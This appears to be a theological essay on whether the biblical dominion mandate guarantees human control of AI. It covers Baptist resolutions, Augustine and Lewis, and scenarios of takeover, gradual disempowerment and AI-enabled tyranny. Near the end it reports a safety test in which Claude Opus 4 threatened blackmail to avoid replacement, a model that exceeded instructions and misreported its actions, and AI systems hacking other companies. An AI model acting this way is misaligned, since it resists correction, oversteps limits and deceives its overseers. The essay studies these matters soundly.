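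He also listed "the possibility of advanced AGI systems" among the issues that were "not pressing yet". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks a human can. The drafters wanted to give Christians categories for thinking about such systems when they arrived. This makes it even less likely that the drafters meant to predict who would control them.

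Russell Moore, the ERLC's president at the time, told The Christian Post that people who expect machines to replicate consciousness are mistaken, and that he worried instead about augmented reality and sex robots. Strode reported that at the launch Moore spoke of "the temptation to outsource moral decisions to algorithms", so he evidently thought people could hand over a good deal of their moral decision-making.

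### Dominion after an oil spill

Southern Baptists had already had to think about dominion during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a conspicuous loss of human control. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the oil rig killed eleven workers, and oil began to pour into the Gulf of Mexico. The well's blowout preventer, an emergency shut-off device on the sea floor, failed to seal it, and engineers needed 87 days to stop the flow.

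In June 2010, while oil was still leaking into the Gulf of Mexico, the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution about the spill at its annual meeting in Orlando. The resolution describes human dominion as one of "stewardship and protection" and adds that it "is not unlimited, as though we were gods and not creatures" (Southern Baptist Convention, 2010).

The messengers mainly meant a limit on the right to rule. They concluded that people and industries answer to "higher standards than to profit alone", and Moore, who chaired the resolutions committee, told Baptist News Global (*SBC resolutions highlight Gulf, family, homosexuality*, 2010) that the line referred to a responsibility to use less petroleum. But the messengers also asked government and industry to ensure that nobody was "again caught without planning for such possibilities", and to look for ways to make such accidents less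 likely. They believed that God had given humans dominion over the sea and its creatures, and they thought humans might lose control of an oil well again unless they took precautions.

An oil well is an imperfect comparison with AI because it has no goals and does not resist the people who try to cap it. Still, Moore was running the ERLC when it released the statement on AI nine years later, and he is unlikely to have come to believe by then that the dominion mandate prevents technological disasters.

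### From the 2023 resolution to Alabama

The messengers first voted on AI in New Orleans in June 2023. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* describes the resolution as probably the first statement on the ethics of AI from a major denominational body. Resolutions do not bind Southern Baptists, but a former head of the ERLC calls them "a serious indicator" of what they agree on at a particular time (The Christian Post, 2023).

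The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* cites Genesis 1:26–28 but does not use the word "dominion". The convention's messengers cite the verses to show that God gave humans the abilities they use to make technology. They expect AI to "surpass human ability in particular ways" and warn that it may have "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes". They say that Christians must engage and shape AI before it affects their communities, and they call on leaders in government and industry to regulate it with the utmost care.

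"Usurp" appears again in the last line, where the messengers confess that no technology "will ever be able to usurp the sovereignty and power of God". The 2019 signers had used the word twice, with "should" about human dominion and with "will" about God. The messengers kept only the use about God. Their assurance is stronger than anything in the 2019 statement, but it concerns God's power, and they evidently did not think it made regulation unnecessary.

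The ERLC's 2025 guide follows the same pattern. RaShan Frost, its director of research, writes in the foreword that technology is a manifestation of the creation mandate. The guide then refers to God's "sovereign control over all things, including even the most advanced AI systems". Elsewhere it expresses concern about how much tools influence the people who use them, saying that "we are discipled by our tools".

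Most of the guide consists of twelve practical problems for pastors, none of which involves a machine that nobody can stop. In one, a lonely teenager has grown attached to a chatbot and has been discussing self-harm with it. The guide recommends honest conversation, shared access to his devices, professional help if necessary and full use of any parental controls. It treats control over the chatbot as something parents may not yet have and will have to work for.

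The ERLC's policy page still quotes Article 12's assurance that nothing humans create can thwart God's plan or supplant them as his image bearers. A reader who saw only that sentence could easily take it as a promise that machines will never be in charge. The ERLC also says there that it supports efforts to shape AI in ways consistent with human flourishing.

In June 2026 the messengers met in Orlando again and adopted eleven resolutions, none of them about AI, according to the list in Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026). The closest was about the physically gathered church "in a Digital Age". Its text in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* states that digital tools "cannot replace the personal ministry of pastors and members". This "cannot" is about what counts as a church. A congregation could move entirely online, but the messengers would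 say that it had stopped being a church in the New Testament sense. Waggoner (2026) reports in *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings with AI in Christian Ministry* that, a few days before the vote, Southern Baptist leaders released separate guidance on how pastors should use AI.

At their state convention on 17 and 18 November that year, Alabama's Baptists adopted four resolutions, one of which dealt with concerns about AI, according to *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (The Alabama Baptist, 2026). The headline of Yaffee's (2026) report, *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, makes a claim about the status of machines, as the 2019 statement did. That claim does not guarantee human control, because a machine that does not bear God's image might still be very hard to turn off.

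## Whether the mandate covers machines

In Genesis 1, God gives humans rule over fish, birds, livestock, creeping things and the earth, before humans have made anything. The third premise of the reassuring argument is that AI falls within what God gave, so anyone who holds it has to explain how this list includes AI.

The absence of machines from Genesis 1 proves little. Their absence from Psalm 8 is slightly more awkward for the view that the mandate covers machines, because David lived among human-made things such as harps, slings and chariots. Yet he lists only animals under human feet, and he describes what humans rule as the works of God's hands.

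### Finding AI in the list

The simplest argument that the mandate covers AI relies on the word "earth". AI runs on chips made from silicon, copper and other materials dug out of the ground. The NET translators count mining as a way of subduing the earth, and in Deuteronomy 8:9 Moses mentions iron and copper among the attractions of the promised land. If dominion includes digging up copper, it would be odd for it not to cover what people make from the copper.

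But in Genesis 2:7 God forms the man from the dust of the ground, so if dominion covered everything made of earth, people would have dominion over one another. A defender can reply that humans are exempt because God told them to rule. That is reasonable, but it means a thing's material doesn't settle whether humans have dominion over it.

Another way to include AI is to cite the "all things" of Hebrews 2:8, but the same verse says that some of those things are not yet under human control.

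In her June 2020 Christianity Today essay, Joanna Ng assumes without argument that the mandate covers AI, making this one of the four "biblical pillars" from which she starts. She asks whether the superintelligent machine she objects to might be "unattainable by nature", but she doesn't cite Genesis 1:28 to answer the question. She tells her readers that "it is up to us" to subdue the earth lovingly, by building AI that helps to heal the sick and relieve overworked people. She therefore treats the mandate as a duty that engineers might neglect.

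Ng also changes AI's role over the course of the essay, from one of the things humans should subdue to something they should use to subdue the rest.

### Subjects and tools

Michael Bird gives AI only the second of these roles. His article on the creation mandate groups AI with the plough, the Bunsen burner and the microphone. He says, for example, that AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is helping humanity to "subdue" the microbial world. Here humans rule the microbes, and AI helps them do it. If AI is only a tool for ruling, the question of whether the mandate places it under human rule would be somewhat misplaced.

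Derek Schuurman, a computer scientist at Calvin University, takes a similar view in the Theopolis Institute's *AI and the Danger of Ontological Confusion*. He follows the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who saw machines as extending limited human capacities, as a telescope extends eyesight. The Vatican note on AI likewise calls it "an extension of human power", and so presents malicious users as a greater concern than the machines themselves.

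However, something can be both a subject and a tool. The ox is on David's list of animals under human feet, and farmers also use it to plough. So AI could be a tool and still fall under the mandate.

A tool of government isn't necessarily obedient, either. The Praetorian Guard existed to protect the Roman emperor, but in March 193 its soldiers murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold his throne to the highest bidder. Bird evidently doesn't think that AI's status as a tool will keep it under control, because he asks for guardrails and warns against letting it "become God-like in its power". Schuurman adds McLuhan's warning that people lose the abilities their tools extend. Drivers, for example, become less fit to walk, and Schuurman fears that people who hand their thinking to AI will get worse at it.

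### The carpenter's god

When biblical writers describe people in thrall to something they have made, they usually mean idols. Psalm 115:4–8 mocks gods of silver and gold, "the work of human hands", which have mouths but cannot speak and eyes but cannot see. In Isaiah 44 a man cuts down a tree and burns half of it to cook and keep warm. He carves the other half into a god, bows down to it and asks it to save him.

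Isaiah's joke depends on the man having complete control of the wood, since he could burn his god whenever he liked. Yet Isaiah says the man "cannot deliver himself" (44:20), because he is deluded about what he is holding. The tree clearly fell under the mandate, since it was part of the earth and he had the right to cut it down. So even if AI falls under the mandate too, people could still end up serving it.

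The Vatican applies these passages to AI, warning that AI may be more seductive than the old idols because it can speak, or at least seems to. It also quotes the Book of Wisdom, which is in Catholic Bibles, on why idolatry is absurd: the maker is better than his idol, since he is alive and the idol never was. But it doesn't infer that people are safe from what they make. It thinks people who look to AI as something greater than themselves are really worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work".

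Psalm 115 says that those who make idols become like them. Brad Littlejohn, who works on technology policy, applies this line to AI in Theopolis Institute's *Becoming What We Make*. He says AI companies have built their systems to imitate people and have measured success by how well the systems match human performance, so it is hardly surprising that people now measure themselves against the systems. He thinks students who get AI to do their work are coming to accept that only output matters.

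The comparison with idols is imperfect because AI can do things. The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI* (2025) contrasts the mute idols of the Psalms with the image in Revelation 13:15, which speaks and has people killed for refusing to worship it. According to Revelation 13:14, humans make this image on a beast's instructions. So at least one biblical writer describes a human-made object that has the power of life and death over humans.

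This is awkward for anyone who thinks the Bible guarantees that humans will control whatever they make, but I would not put much weight on it as a forecast about AI.

Revelation is full of symbols, and many scholars connect the image with the worship of Roman emperors. The image also gets its power from the beast, not from the people who built it. Real talking statues usually had a person operating them. Barlow describes a stone falcon from a temple at Karanis in Egypt, with a shaft running through its body to the beak. A priest in a hidden room used it to answer worshippers' questions, so the priest influenced the worshippers, whatever they believed about the falcon.

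### Barlow's image of man

Jonathan Barlow's 2026 essay for the Theopolis Institute classifies AI differently. Barlow suggests that humans have made AI in their image, just as God made humans in his. He calls AI *imago hominis*, the image of man, in three senses. It does some of what humans do, such as using language and completing tasks. It has a role of service, which its makers instil through a kind of "catechesis", the further training that makes a model courteous and helpful. And it has a social presence, because it learned from human writing and people relate to it accordingly.

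Barlow concludes that AI is "a new thing", neither animal nor human, but "suitable to help men and women in their divine callings". The word "suitable" recalls Genesis 2, where God brings Adam the animals to name, but none is a suitable helper.

If Barlow is right, AI is neither one of the creatures that God lists in Genesis 1 nor one of their rulers. Human authority over AI would then come mainly from the fact that humans made it. Barlow thinks the image of God is partly the job of ruling on God's behalf, so by analogy AI would have a job to do on behalf of humans.

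Genesis is not an encouraging precedent, because humans disobey God two chapters after he makes them in his image. God could still curse the ground and expel them from Eden, but an AI company has no comparable power over what it makes. Barlow acknowledges that his analogy has a great many gaps.

Following the theologian Robert Jenson, Barlow also says that God actively keeps his creatures distinct from himself, and that humans must do something similar with AI. He calls this "a priestly discipline of separation we exercise daily". It might involve avoiding personal pronouns for machines, or keeping machines out of parts of human life, as the Israelites kept stonecutters' tools away from the temple while they were building it. People can neglect a daily discipline, so his proposal fits the task reading better than the promise reading.

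Schuurman dislikes the phrase "image of man" because he thinks it will blur the line between people and machines. It reminds him of *Frankenstein*, in which the creature tells his maker, "I ought to be thy Adam". Later the creature says, "You are my creator, but I am your master; obey!" In Theopolis Institute's *Perfect Love Casts Out AI Doomerism*, Isaac Willour doubts that a chatbot can accurately reflect the human image and warns against crediting AI with agency that belongs only to creatures and God.

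Littlejohn's objection bears more directly on control. Barlow writes that AI systems "are accomplishing the things we assign them to do", and Littlejohn replies, "Well, yes, sometimes." He cites a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. By his account, AI systems conspired to find weaknesses in their builders' software and hack other companies. Littlejohn likes to think of himself as a postmillennialist, but he says it is not yet clear whether people can restrain the dangers of AI while enjoying its benefits.

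### Augustine on ruling the irrational

In the early fifth century the North African bishop Augustine, in *De Civitate Dei* (*The City of God*), used Genesis 1:26 to argue that slavery is not part of the natural order. God told humans to rule fish, birds and creeping things. Augustine infers that God wanted his rational creature to rule only irrational ones, "not man over man, but man over the beasts". He points out that the first righteous men were shepherds rather than kings, and that the word "slave" does not appear in the Bible until Noah uses it to punish his son's sin. Slavery, he concludes, came into the world through sin. (He still thought that slaves should obey their masters.)

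Calvin treats David's list of animals as examples, but Augustine treats the list in Genesis as a limit. Augustine's criterion is whether a creature can reason, so what his view implies for AI depends on whether AI can reason.

If AI is a mere instrument, with no more reason than a plough, Augustine would probably place it below humans. Although he is writing about animals, elsewhere in the same work he discusses beasts and trees together with other things that lack intelligence, sensation or life. He also ranks living things above lifeless ones, animals above trees, humans above cattle, and angels above humans. An instrument would come at the bottom, and humans would have as much right to rule it as they have to rule anything.

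But a low rank doesn't make something controllable. On Augustine's scale an avalanche ranks below any plant, yet nobody has effective control of an avalanche. If AI is an instrument, it cannot want to rule anyone, so people who use it to rule others are still exercising the rule of man over man, which Augustine says God did not intend.

Barlow thinks the best AI models already reason in several ways familiar to humans, while the Vatican maintains that AI performs tasks without being able to think, and that any "thinking" by machines is only calculation. If Barlow is right and Augustine's limit holds, Genesis 1:26 gives humans no right to rule those models. The reassuring argument would then be least likely to cover the most capable systems, which have the best claim to reason and which people worry most about losing control of.

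Augustine was not thinking about machines, and he assumed that whatever is intelligent is also alive and can feel. A machine that reasoned without life or feeling would not fit neatly into his ranking, because it would rank above cattle for its intelligence but below trees for its lack of life.

A defender could argue that reasoning machines remain under the mandate because the image of God, not reason, exempts humans from one another's dominion. This would fit Barlow's view that human dignity rests on a calling fulfilled in Christ, but it would conflict with Augustine, who identified the image with reason in a passage that the Vatican quotes. A defender who argues this way can keep the third premise but has to give up Augustine's argument for limiting dominion.

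Even if the mandate doesn't cover reasoning machines, humans might have other grounds for controlling them. Governments imprison burglars, who can also reason, without appealing to Genesis 1:28. But the reassuring argument works only if the right to control machines comes from the mandate, because the mandate is supposed to guarantee that control.

Augustine's principle also seems to protect humans, since they are rational and nothing in Genesis 1:26 would give a reasoning machine the right to rule them. But he knew that people constantly violate the natural order. He believed that nobody is a slave by nature, yet there were slaves throughout the Roman Empire. He mentions Daniel, who confessed in Babylon that his people's sins had caused their captivity, and he thought that God used even the victories of wicked people to humble the defeated.

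### How much the third premise can support

The third premise is plausible in a modest sense. People make AI from the materials of the earth, using abilities that Christians believe God gave them, and it would be strange if they answered to God for their fields and cattle but not for their computers. Ng's advice to engineers requires little more than this. The New Atlantis essay makes a similar case for stewardship by comparing AI to the wolves that early humans tamed, which could be useful companions but were very dangerous when handled badly.

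The reassuring argument is incomplete, because something can fall under the mandate and still escape human control. Oxen are on David's list, and people have farmed with them for thousands of years, yet the law of Moses includes rules for when an ox gores someone to death (Exodus 21:28–29). If the owner knew the ox was dangerous and failed to keep it in, he is guilty too. These rules presuppose that humans have authority over oxen and sometimes lose control of them.

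A defender might instead give up the third premise and argue indirectly. If God has guaranteed humans effective control of the earth and its animals, then AI can't take farms and fisheries from them, whether or not AI falls under the mandate. Such a guarantee would be valuable because, as the Vatican observes, humanity is already "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines.

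But it would still require the second and fourth premises, and it would protect less than it seems to, because humans are not among the things that God tells humans to rule. Humans could rule everything on that list and still be ruled themselves. Many shepherds in the Roman world, for example, were slaves, even though they decided where the sheep grazed and when to bring them in.

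## Which kinds of lost control the passages leave possible

The fourth premise of the reassuring argument is that dominion includes effective control. This is true if it means only that controlling things is part of the job God gave humans, since subduing the earth takes more than having the authority to do it. But being given a job doesn't guarantee success at it, and people still drown at beaches with lifeguards. The argument needs the stronger claim that whoever has dominion is certain to have effective control, and both the goring ox and the "not yet" of Hebrews 2:8 count against that claim.

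The premise also leaves open which humans must have control and whether they may lose it for a while. Humans could lose control of AI in at least four ways:

- AI systems take control against human wishes and keep it.
- People hand over decisions bit by bit until they can't take them back.
- A few people use AI to rule everyone else.
- Humans lose control for a time and then regain it.

The entries below for the promise reading assume that the fourth premise is true, so that God has promised effective control and not just a right to rule.

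| Outcome | Promise reading | Task reading | Fulfilled-in-Christ reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes control and keeps it | Rules it out | Allows it | Allows it until the world to come |
| People give control away for good | Rules it out | Allows it | Allows it until the world to come |
| A few people rule the rest through AI | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it until the world to come |
| Humans lose control and regain it | Rules it out if human rule must last; allows it if human rule need only succeed in the end | Allows it | Allows it |

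The task reading allows all four because God has told people to rule and people often disobey him. The Eden story counts against the objection that God would not give humans a job and then let them lose the ability to do it forever. He told Adam to keep the garden, and nobody has been able to do that since God expelled him.

On the fulfilled-in-Christ reading, God will have brought his people to glory by the time the world to come arrives. In Revelation 5:10 people from every nation reign on the earth, so neither a machine nor a small group could rule them then. Before that time, the reading rules out no kind of lost control, but it fits most easily with control that humans lose and regain, since on this reading human history as a whole roughly follows that pattern.

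### Control that machines take

The promise reading rules out a permanent takeover, because if humans are certain to have effective control of AI, AI can't have taken it from them.

Some Christians who write about AI take the possibility of a takeover seriously. Wells describes a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned that the company was going to replace it and that an engineer was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair, which Anthropic had made up for the test.

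The evangelical writer Jay Watts mentions similar experiments in a review of a documentary about AI and rejects the promise reading outright. In *The AI Doc*, Watts (2026) writes, "God never promised that man would be the ultimate being within His creation." He points out that Christians already believe they live among spiritual forces beyond their imagination.

A president can give orders to scientific advisers who are more intelligent than she is, so being the highest creature is not quite the same as being in charge. But Watts's point about spiritual forces, like Moffatt's about angels, counts against the promise reading.

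### Control that people give away

AI systems might end up in charge without trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so ordinary people had some influence even where they had no vote. If AI does the work more cheaply, that influence shrinks. A company that keeps people making its decisions will tend to lose business to one that doesn't, so each decision handed to AI may look sensible to whoever hands it over.

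The losses can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn most of their money through AI could lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws could speed up the replacement of workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but have less and less say, and a worse one, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. Humans might remain sovereign in name in either case.

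A defender of the promise reading could say that people who put AI in charge of something are exercising dominion, as a king does when he appoints a minister. That is right as long as the king can dismiss the minister, which the Merovingian kings of the Franks eventually couldn't do. By the early eighth century they still had the throne and the long hair that marked their family, but their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, made the decisions. Charlemagne's biographer Einhard says that the king gave ambassadors the answers he had been taught to give. In 751 the mayor, Pepin, sent King Childeric III to a monastery and took the crown himself.

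The promise reading rules out this outcome because people who can't take their decisions back no longer have effective control. Its defenders must therefore also hold that God would protect humans from their own choices as well as from machines. In Genesis 25, God doesn't stop Esau from selling his birthright to his brother Jacob for bread and lentil stew when he is hungry. According to Hebrews 12:17, Esau later sought the blessing with tears, but it was too late. Paul's statement that God's gifts are irrevocable wouldn't have helped him, because God had not revoked his birthright.

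The RealClearBooks essay on the cultural mandate calls this kind of surrender abdication and sees it in the last century's move towards technocratic organization. It still argues that AI could "restore dominion" if people used it to reassert human control. The word "abdication" may make the process sound too deliberate, though, since it suggests a formal, public act like Edward VIII's signing away the throne in 1936.

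People might even be happy with the result. Marius Dorobantu, a theologian at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, thinks they could voluntarily grant AI most or all power because it is so convenient. In *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Dorobantu (2022) worries that efforts to prevent a catastrophe have led people to assume that any superintelligence that didn't kill them would be good. It might feed them, govern them and solve their problems, and they would in effect be its pets. This would reverse the order in Genesis 1, where humans rule over the animals, by making humans creatures that something else looks after.

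### A few people ruling the rest

The promise reading does not rule out a dictator who controls everyone else through AI. If God promised only that humans would rule the earth, a human dictator would satisfy the promise.

A defender could answer that God gave dominion to everybody. Genesis offers good support for this, since the verbs are plural and God makes both male and female in his image. As Dorobantu notes, people elsewhere in the ancient Near East typically used such language of kings and pharaohs. But if God had promised every person a share in ruling, the promise would have failed long before computers, because most people in history have had very little say in how their rulers used the land. So the defender has to accept either that the promise allows rule by a few or that it has already been broken.

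C. S. Lewis thought that human power over nature always works this way. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he describes what we call man's power over nature as "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". His examples are the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Anyone who can pay may use them in peacetime, but the people who own or sell them can withhold them. The aeroplane also makes people targets for bombs, and the wireless makes them targets for propaganda.

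Lewis uses contraceptives as an example of the power living people have over those who don't exist yet. He points out that each generation decides a good deal about the next one, which can't reply. If one generation learned to shape its descendants however it liked, later generations would be weaker than their ancestors, even if they had much better machines. He imagines a small group, the Conditioners, who use state power and scientific techniques to decide what human beings will be like. Humanity's conquest of nature would then be complete, and a few hundred people would rule billions.

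Genesis contains a case like this. Joseph, who is in charge of Egypt's food supply, stores grain during seven good years because he knows that seven years of famine will follow. This is a successful exercise of dominion, and it saves many lives. But when the famine comes, only Pharaoh has grain. The Egyptians spend all their money on it, then trade their livestock, then offer their land and themselves. "We will be slaves to Pharaoh", they tell Joseph (Genesis 47:25). Meanwhile, Joseph's own family settles in Egypt, where their descendants are fruitful, multiply and fill the land (Exodus 1:7), as God had told humans to do in Genesis 1:28. A few verses later, another Pharaoh enslaves them too.

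Lewis probably overstated his case when he said that power over nature must be power over people. The eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization announced in 1980, protects everyone, including people who have never paid for a vaccine, and nobody can easily withhold that protection. But the United States and Russia kept samples of the virus, so two governments still have something they could use against everyone else.

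AI seems closer to Joseph's grain than to the smallpox vaccine, since the most capable systems belong to a few companies, which can refuse to sell access to them. AI might also remove an old limit on tyrants, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, because a government with AI-run security forces would no longer depend on human soldiers and police. If those forces did exactly as they were told, they would not refuse orders as members of an elite KGB unit did in August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. The unit's members refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

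This suggests a problem with "effective control" itself. Better control of machines makes an AI takeover less likely, but it would also help a tyrant. Humans could command every machine on earth, and dominion could seem complete, even though most humans had lost their say.

Lewis also doubted that even the few would be in charge. His Conditioners have stopped believing in any moral law above themselves, so they have no reason to prefer one of their impulses to another. They follow the strongest, which comes from heredity, digestion or the weather. Nature therefore rules the Conditioners and, through them, everyone else. This part of the argument applies only to rulers who have rejected morality altogether. It doesn't cover the many tyrants who sincerely believed they were serving God or justice, though their subjects were not much better off.

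### Control that people lose and regain

Even ten years under the control of machines would break a promise that human rule will continue without interruption. Postmillennialists expect only that human rule will succeed in the end, which could still happen after a temporary loss of control.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives some secular reasons to expect setbacks and recoveries. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster, with each change reinforcing the others and no meaningful opposition. He thinks people would notice what was happening to them, argue about what it meant and organise against it, so the future could branch or reverse. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

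Jedlička makes a permanent loss of control look less inevitable, but doesn't rule it out. His own list of social processes includes "lock-in", where earlier choices make later ones very hard to change. He also expects serious conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, and the side that wants to keep human control might lose, as the Merovingians' supporters did.

### If the image of God is the job of ruling

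Middleton defends the royal reading of Genesis 1, in which the image of God is an office of rule. On this reading, humans who lost control of the earth might seem to lose the image as well.

Another argument that humans will keep control starts from Genesis 9:6, which comes after the Fall and the flood and still describes humans as made in God's image. Many Christians believe that nothing can take the image away. If the image consists in ruling, and humans can't lose the image, then humans can't stop ruling.

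But Genesis 9:6 forbids murder because God made humans in his image. A murder victim has lost all control, even of his own body, yet the verse treats his killing as an offence against that image. So the image can't consist in the effective control that each person has. A defender could say that it belongs to humanity collectively, and that humanity still rules when one man dies. On that view, though, if machines ever ruled all of us, the verse's reason for not killing us would no longer apply at a time when we would most need its protection.

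Dorobantu raises a different problem for the royal reading. For centuries most theologians located the image of God in reason or some other mental capacity. After Darwin this became harder to defend, because other animals share many of these capacities to some degree, so many theologians came to locate the image in the work God gives humans instead. This works well as long as humans are the most capable creatures on earth, but Dorobantu asks whether robots that became better than us at ruling the world would be better representatives of God, and so better images of him.

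He doesn't think the standard is very high. Humans have caused enormous suffering to animals through industrial farming, and they are heating the atmosphere. A superintelligent AI could in theory be a better steward of creation.

One answer is that God appointed humans, and being better at a job doesn't by itself give anyone the position. The history of kingship has precedents for and against this view. King Haakon remained king of Norway while others governed it. But before Pepin deposed Childeric, he asked Pope Zachary whether it was right for the Franks to have kings without power. According to annals from the court of Pepin's family, the pope replied that it was better to call the man with the power king. If the image of God works as Zachary thought kingship did, AI could acquire it by taking over. Genesis favours the first view, because God announces that he will make humans in his image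 before they have ruled anything.

Dorobantu's own answer draws on the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, who described the human vocation as priestly. On this account, God made the world so that humans could freely raise it towards him and meet him in it. Running the world efficiently is only part of that task, and a machine that did it better would not have taken our place. Dorobantu therefore advises theologians to put more weight on the spiritual side of dominion and less on its historical side, "where AI may indeed outmatch us".

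This reading protects the image of God but means giving up the fourth premise. If dominion is essentially a priestly task, humans could carry it out while AI systems ran the farms, the banks and the armies, just as Christians have worshipped God in prison.

Dorobantu also considers the view that the image of God lies in relationships with God and other people. He argues that close relationships require vulnerability, and that a robot with backup copies on several computers would be almost invulnerable. He also argues that it would be too coldly rational to fall in love. This picture of AI is outdated, since today's chatbots learn from human writing and can sound warm, needy or hurt. But sounding hurt doesn't show that a chatbot has anything to lose, so his point about vulnerability may still hold.

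Other theologians disagree about whether robots could bear the image of God at all. *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* (Dorobantu, 2022) reviews several of their views. Anne Foerst thinks the image lies solely in God's mandate for stewardship, so any sufficiently intelligent creature could choose to take up that mandate. Karen O'Donnell argues similarly. Jordan Wales replies that outward performance isn't enough, because a person needs consciousness and an inner life, which he thinks current AI methods can't produce. Herzfeld doubts that AI will ever be capable of a genuine relationship.

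Foerst's view is the most troubling for the reassuring argument because, if robots could take up the mandate, Genesis 1:28 would not even show that God wants humans in particular to rule. Wales and Herzfeld avoid this problem, but only by basing the image of God on something other than control. A person with an inner life and people who love her can still be under the control of a machine that has neither. The 2019 statement's assurance that nothing will supplant humans as God's image bearers likewise does not guarantee that humans will stay in control.

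### Control of AI in late 2026

In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, the AI company Anthropic claimed that its models were very unlikely to have undetected severe and pervasive misalignment, that is, to be pursuing harmful aims across a wide range of situations without anyone having noticed. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

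Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training (the attempt to give models the aims their developers intend). They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied solely on the company's internal version of the report.

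In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that AI might speed up AI research. METR again judged that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In late September, OpenAI dropped the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that the tests found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*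 (2026). The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

People had effective control of GPT-6.1 Astra in the sense that matters most, since they found the fault and kept the model off the market. They had less control over what it did during a task, which is already evidence against the fourth premise if that premise means machines will always do as humans tell them.

People have to read the passages to learn what God promised, because evidence of this kind can't show it. Continued human control would do little to confirm the promise reading, since good engineering or weak models would explain it equally well. A serious but temporary loss of control would refute the version in which human rule can never lapse, unless its defenders said that God had guaranteed only the right to rule, which would mean giving up the fourth premise. A loss that looked permanent would be harder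 to interpret, because nobody living through it could be sure that it would never end.

The METR researchers' explanation for the low risk should also make Christians cautious about treating it as a sign of God's protection. If the models were safe in July mainly because there was a lot they couldn't do, that reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

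## Whether a promise would make human effort unnecessary

In at least one biblical story, God promises a result and people still have to bring it about, so a promise that humans will keep control of AI might not make human effort unnecessary. The promise and task readings may therefore be compatible. They seem to conflict because a task can fail, whereas a guaranteed result seems to leave people with nothing to do. An AI company that accepted the promise reading, for example, might ask why it should pay for safety tests.

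### Paul's shipwreck

In Acts 27 the apostle Paul is a prisoner on a grain ship bound for Italy. He advises against leaving harbour in Crete so late in the year, but the centurion guarding him follows the advice of the pilot and the owner instead. A storm catches the ship. The crew can't head into the wind, so they let the ship drift for two weeks, and eventually everyone gives up hope.

Paul then tells them that an angel visited him in the night. He says they will lose the ship but nobody will die, because God has granted him the lives of everyone sailing with him (27:22–24). He adds that he trusts God to do exactly what the angel said.

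On the fourteenth night the sailors find that the water is getting shallower and drop four anchors from the stern. Then they try to escape by lowering the ship's boat, pretending they are going to lay more anchors from the bow. Paul tells the centurion and his soldiers, "Unless these men stay in the ship, you cannot be saved" (27:31). The soldiers cut the ropes and let the boat drift away.

In the morning the ship runs aground and starts to break up. The soldiers want to kill the prisoners so that none can swim away, but the centurion stops them because he wants to save Paul. All 276 people reach the shore, some of them on planks. Acts reports no miracle between the angel's visit and the landing. God keeps his promise through sailors who take soundings and drop anchors, soldiers who cut the ship's boat loose, and a centurion who has come to like Paul.

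Christians disagree about what would have happened if the soldiers had ignored Paul. Some think the question hardly arises, because God had settled both that the sailors would stay and that everyone would live. Others think the promise had an unspoken condition, so the passengers could have drowned without God breaking his word. Jeremiah 18:9–10 supports the second view, since God says there that he may announce good things for a nation and then reconsider if it does evil.

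The soldiers had to cut the ropes whichever side of the disagreement was right. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, rejected Calvin's doctrine of predestination. But he wrote in his notes on this verse that God never meant his promises to encourage people to act irrationally or do nothing, and Calvin would have agreed.

So an event can be promised and still be a task for humans. Both readings of Genesis 1:28 are compatible with humans having work to do, though they still differ about whether humans can fail permanently.

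### The lazy argument

The worry that certainty makes effort pointless is older than Christianity. Greek philosophers called it the lazy argument, and Cicero records a version about illness in *On Fate*. According to this argument, you are fated either to recover or not to recover, whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. By the same reasoning, if God has guaranteed human control of AI, humans will keep it whether or not a company runs another test.

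The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that some events are fated together. An oracle could tell King Laius that he would have a son, but adding "whether or not he sleeps with a woman" would be absurd. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover because she calls a doctor. The lazy argument goes wrong at the words "whether or not", because an outcome can be certain and still depend on what people do.

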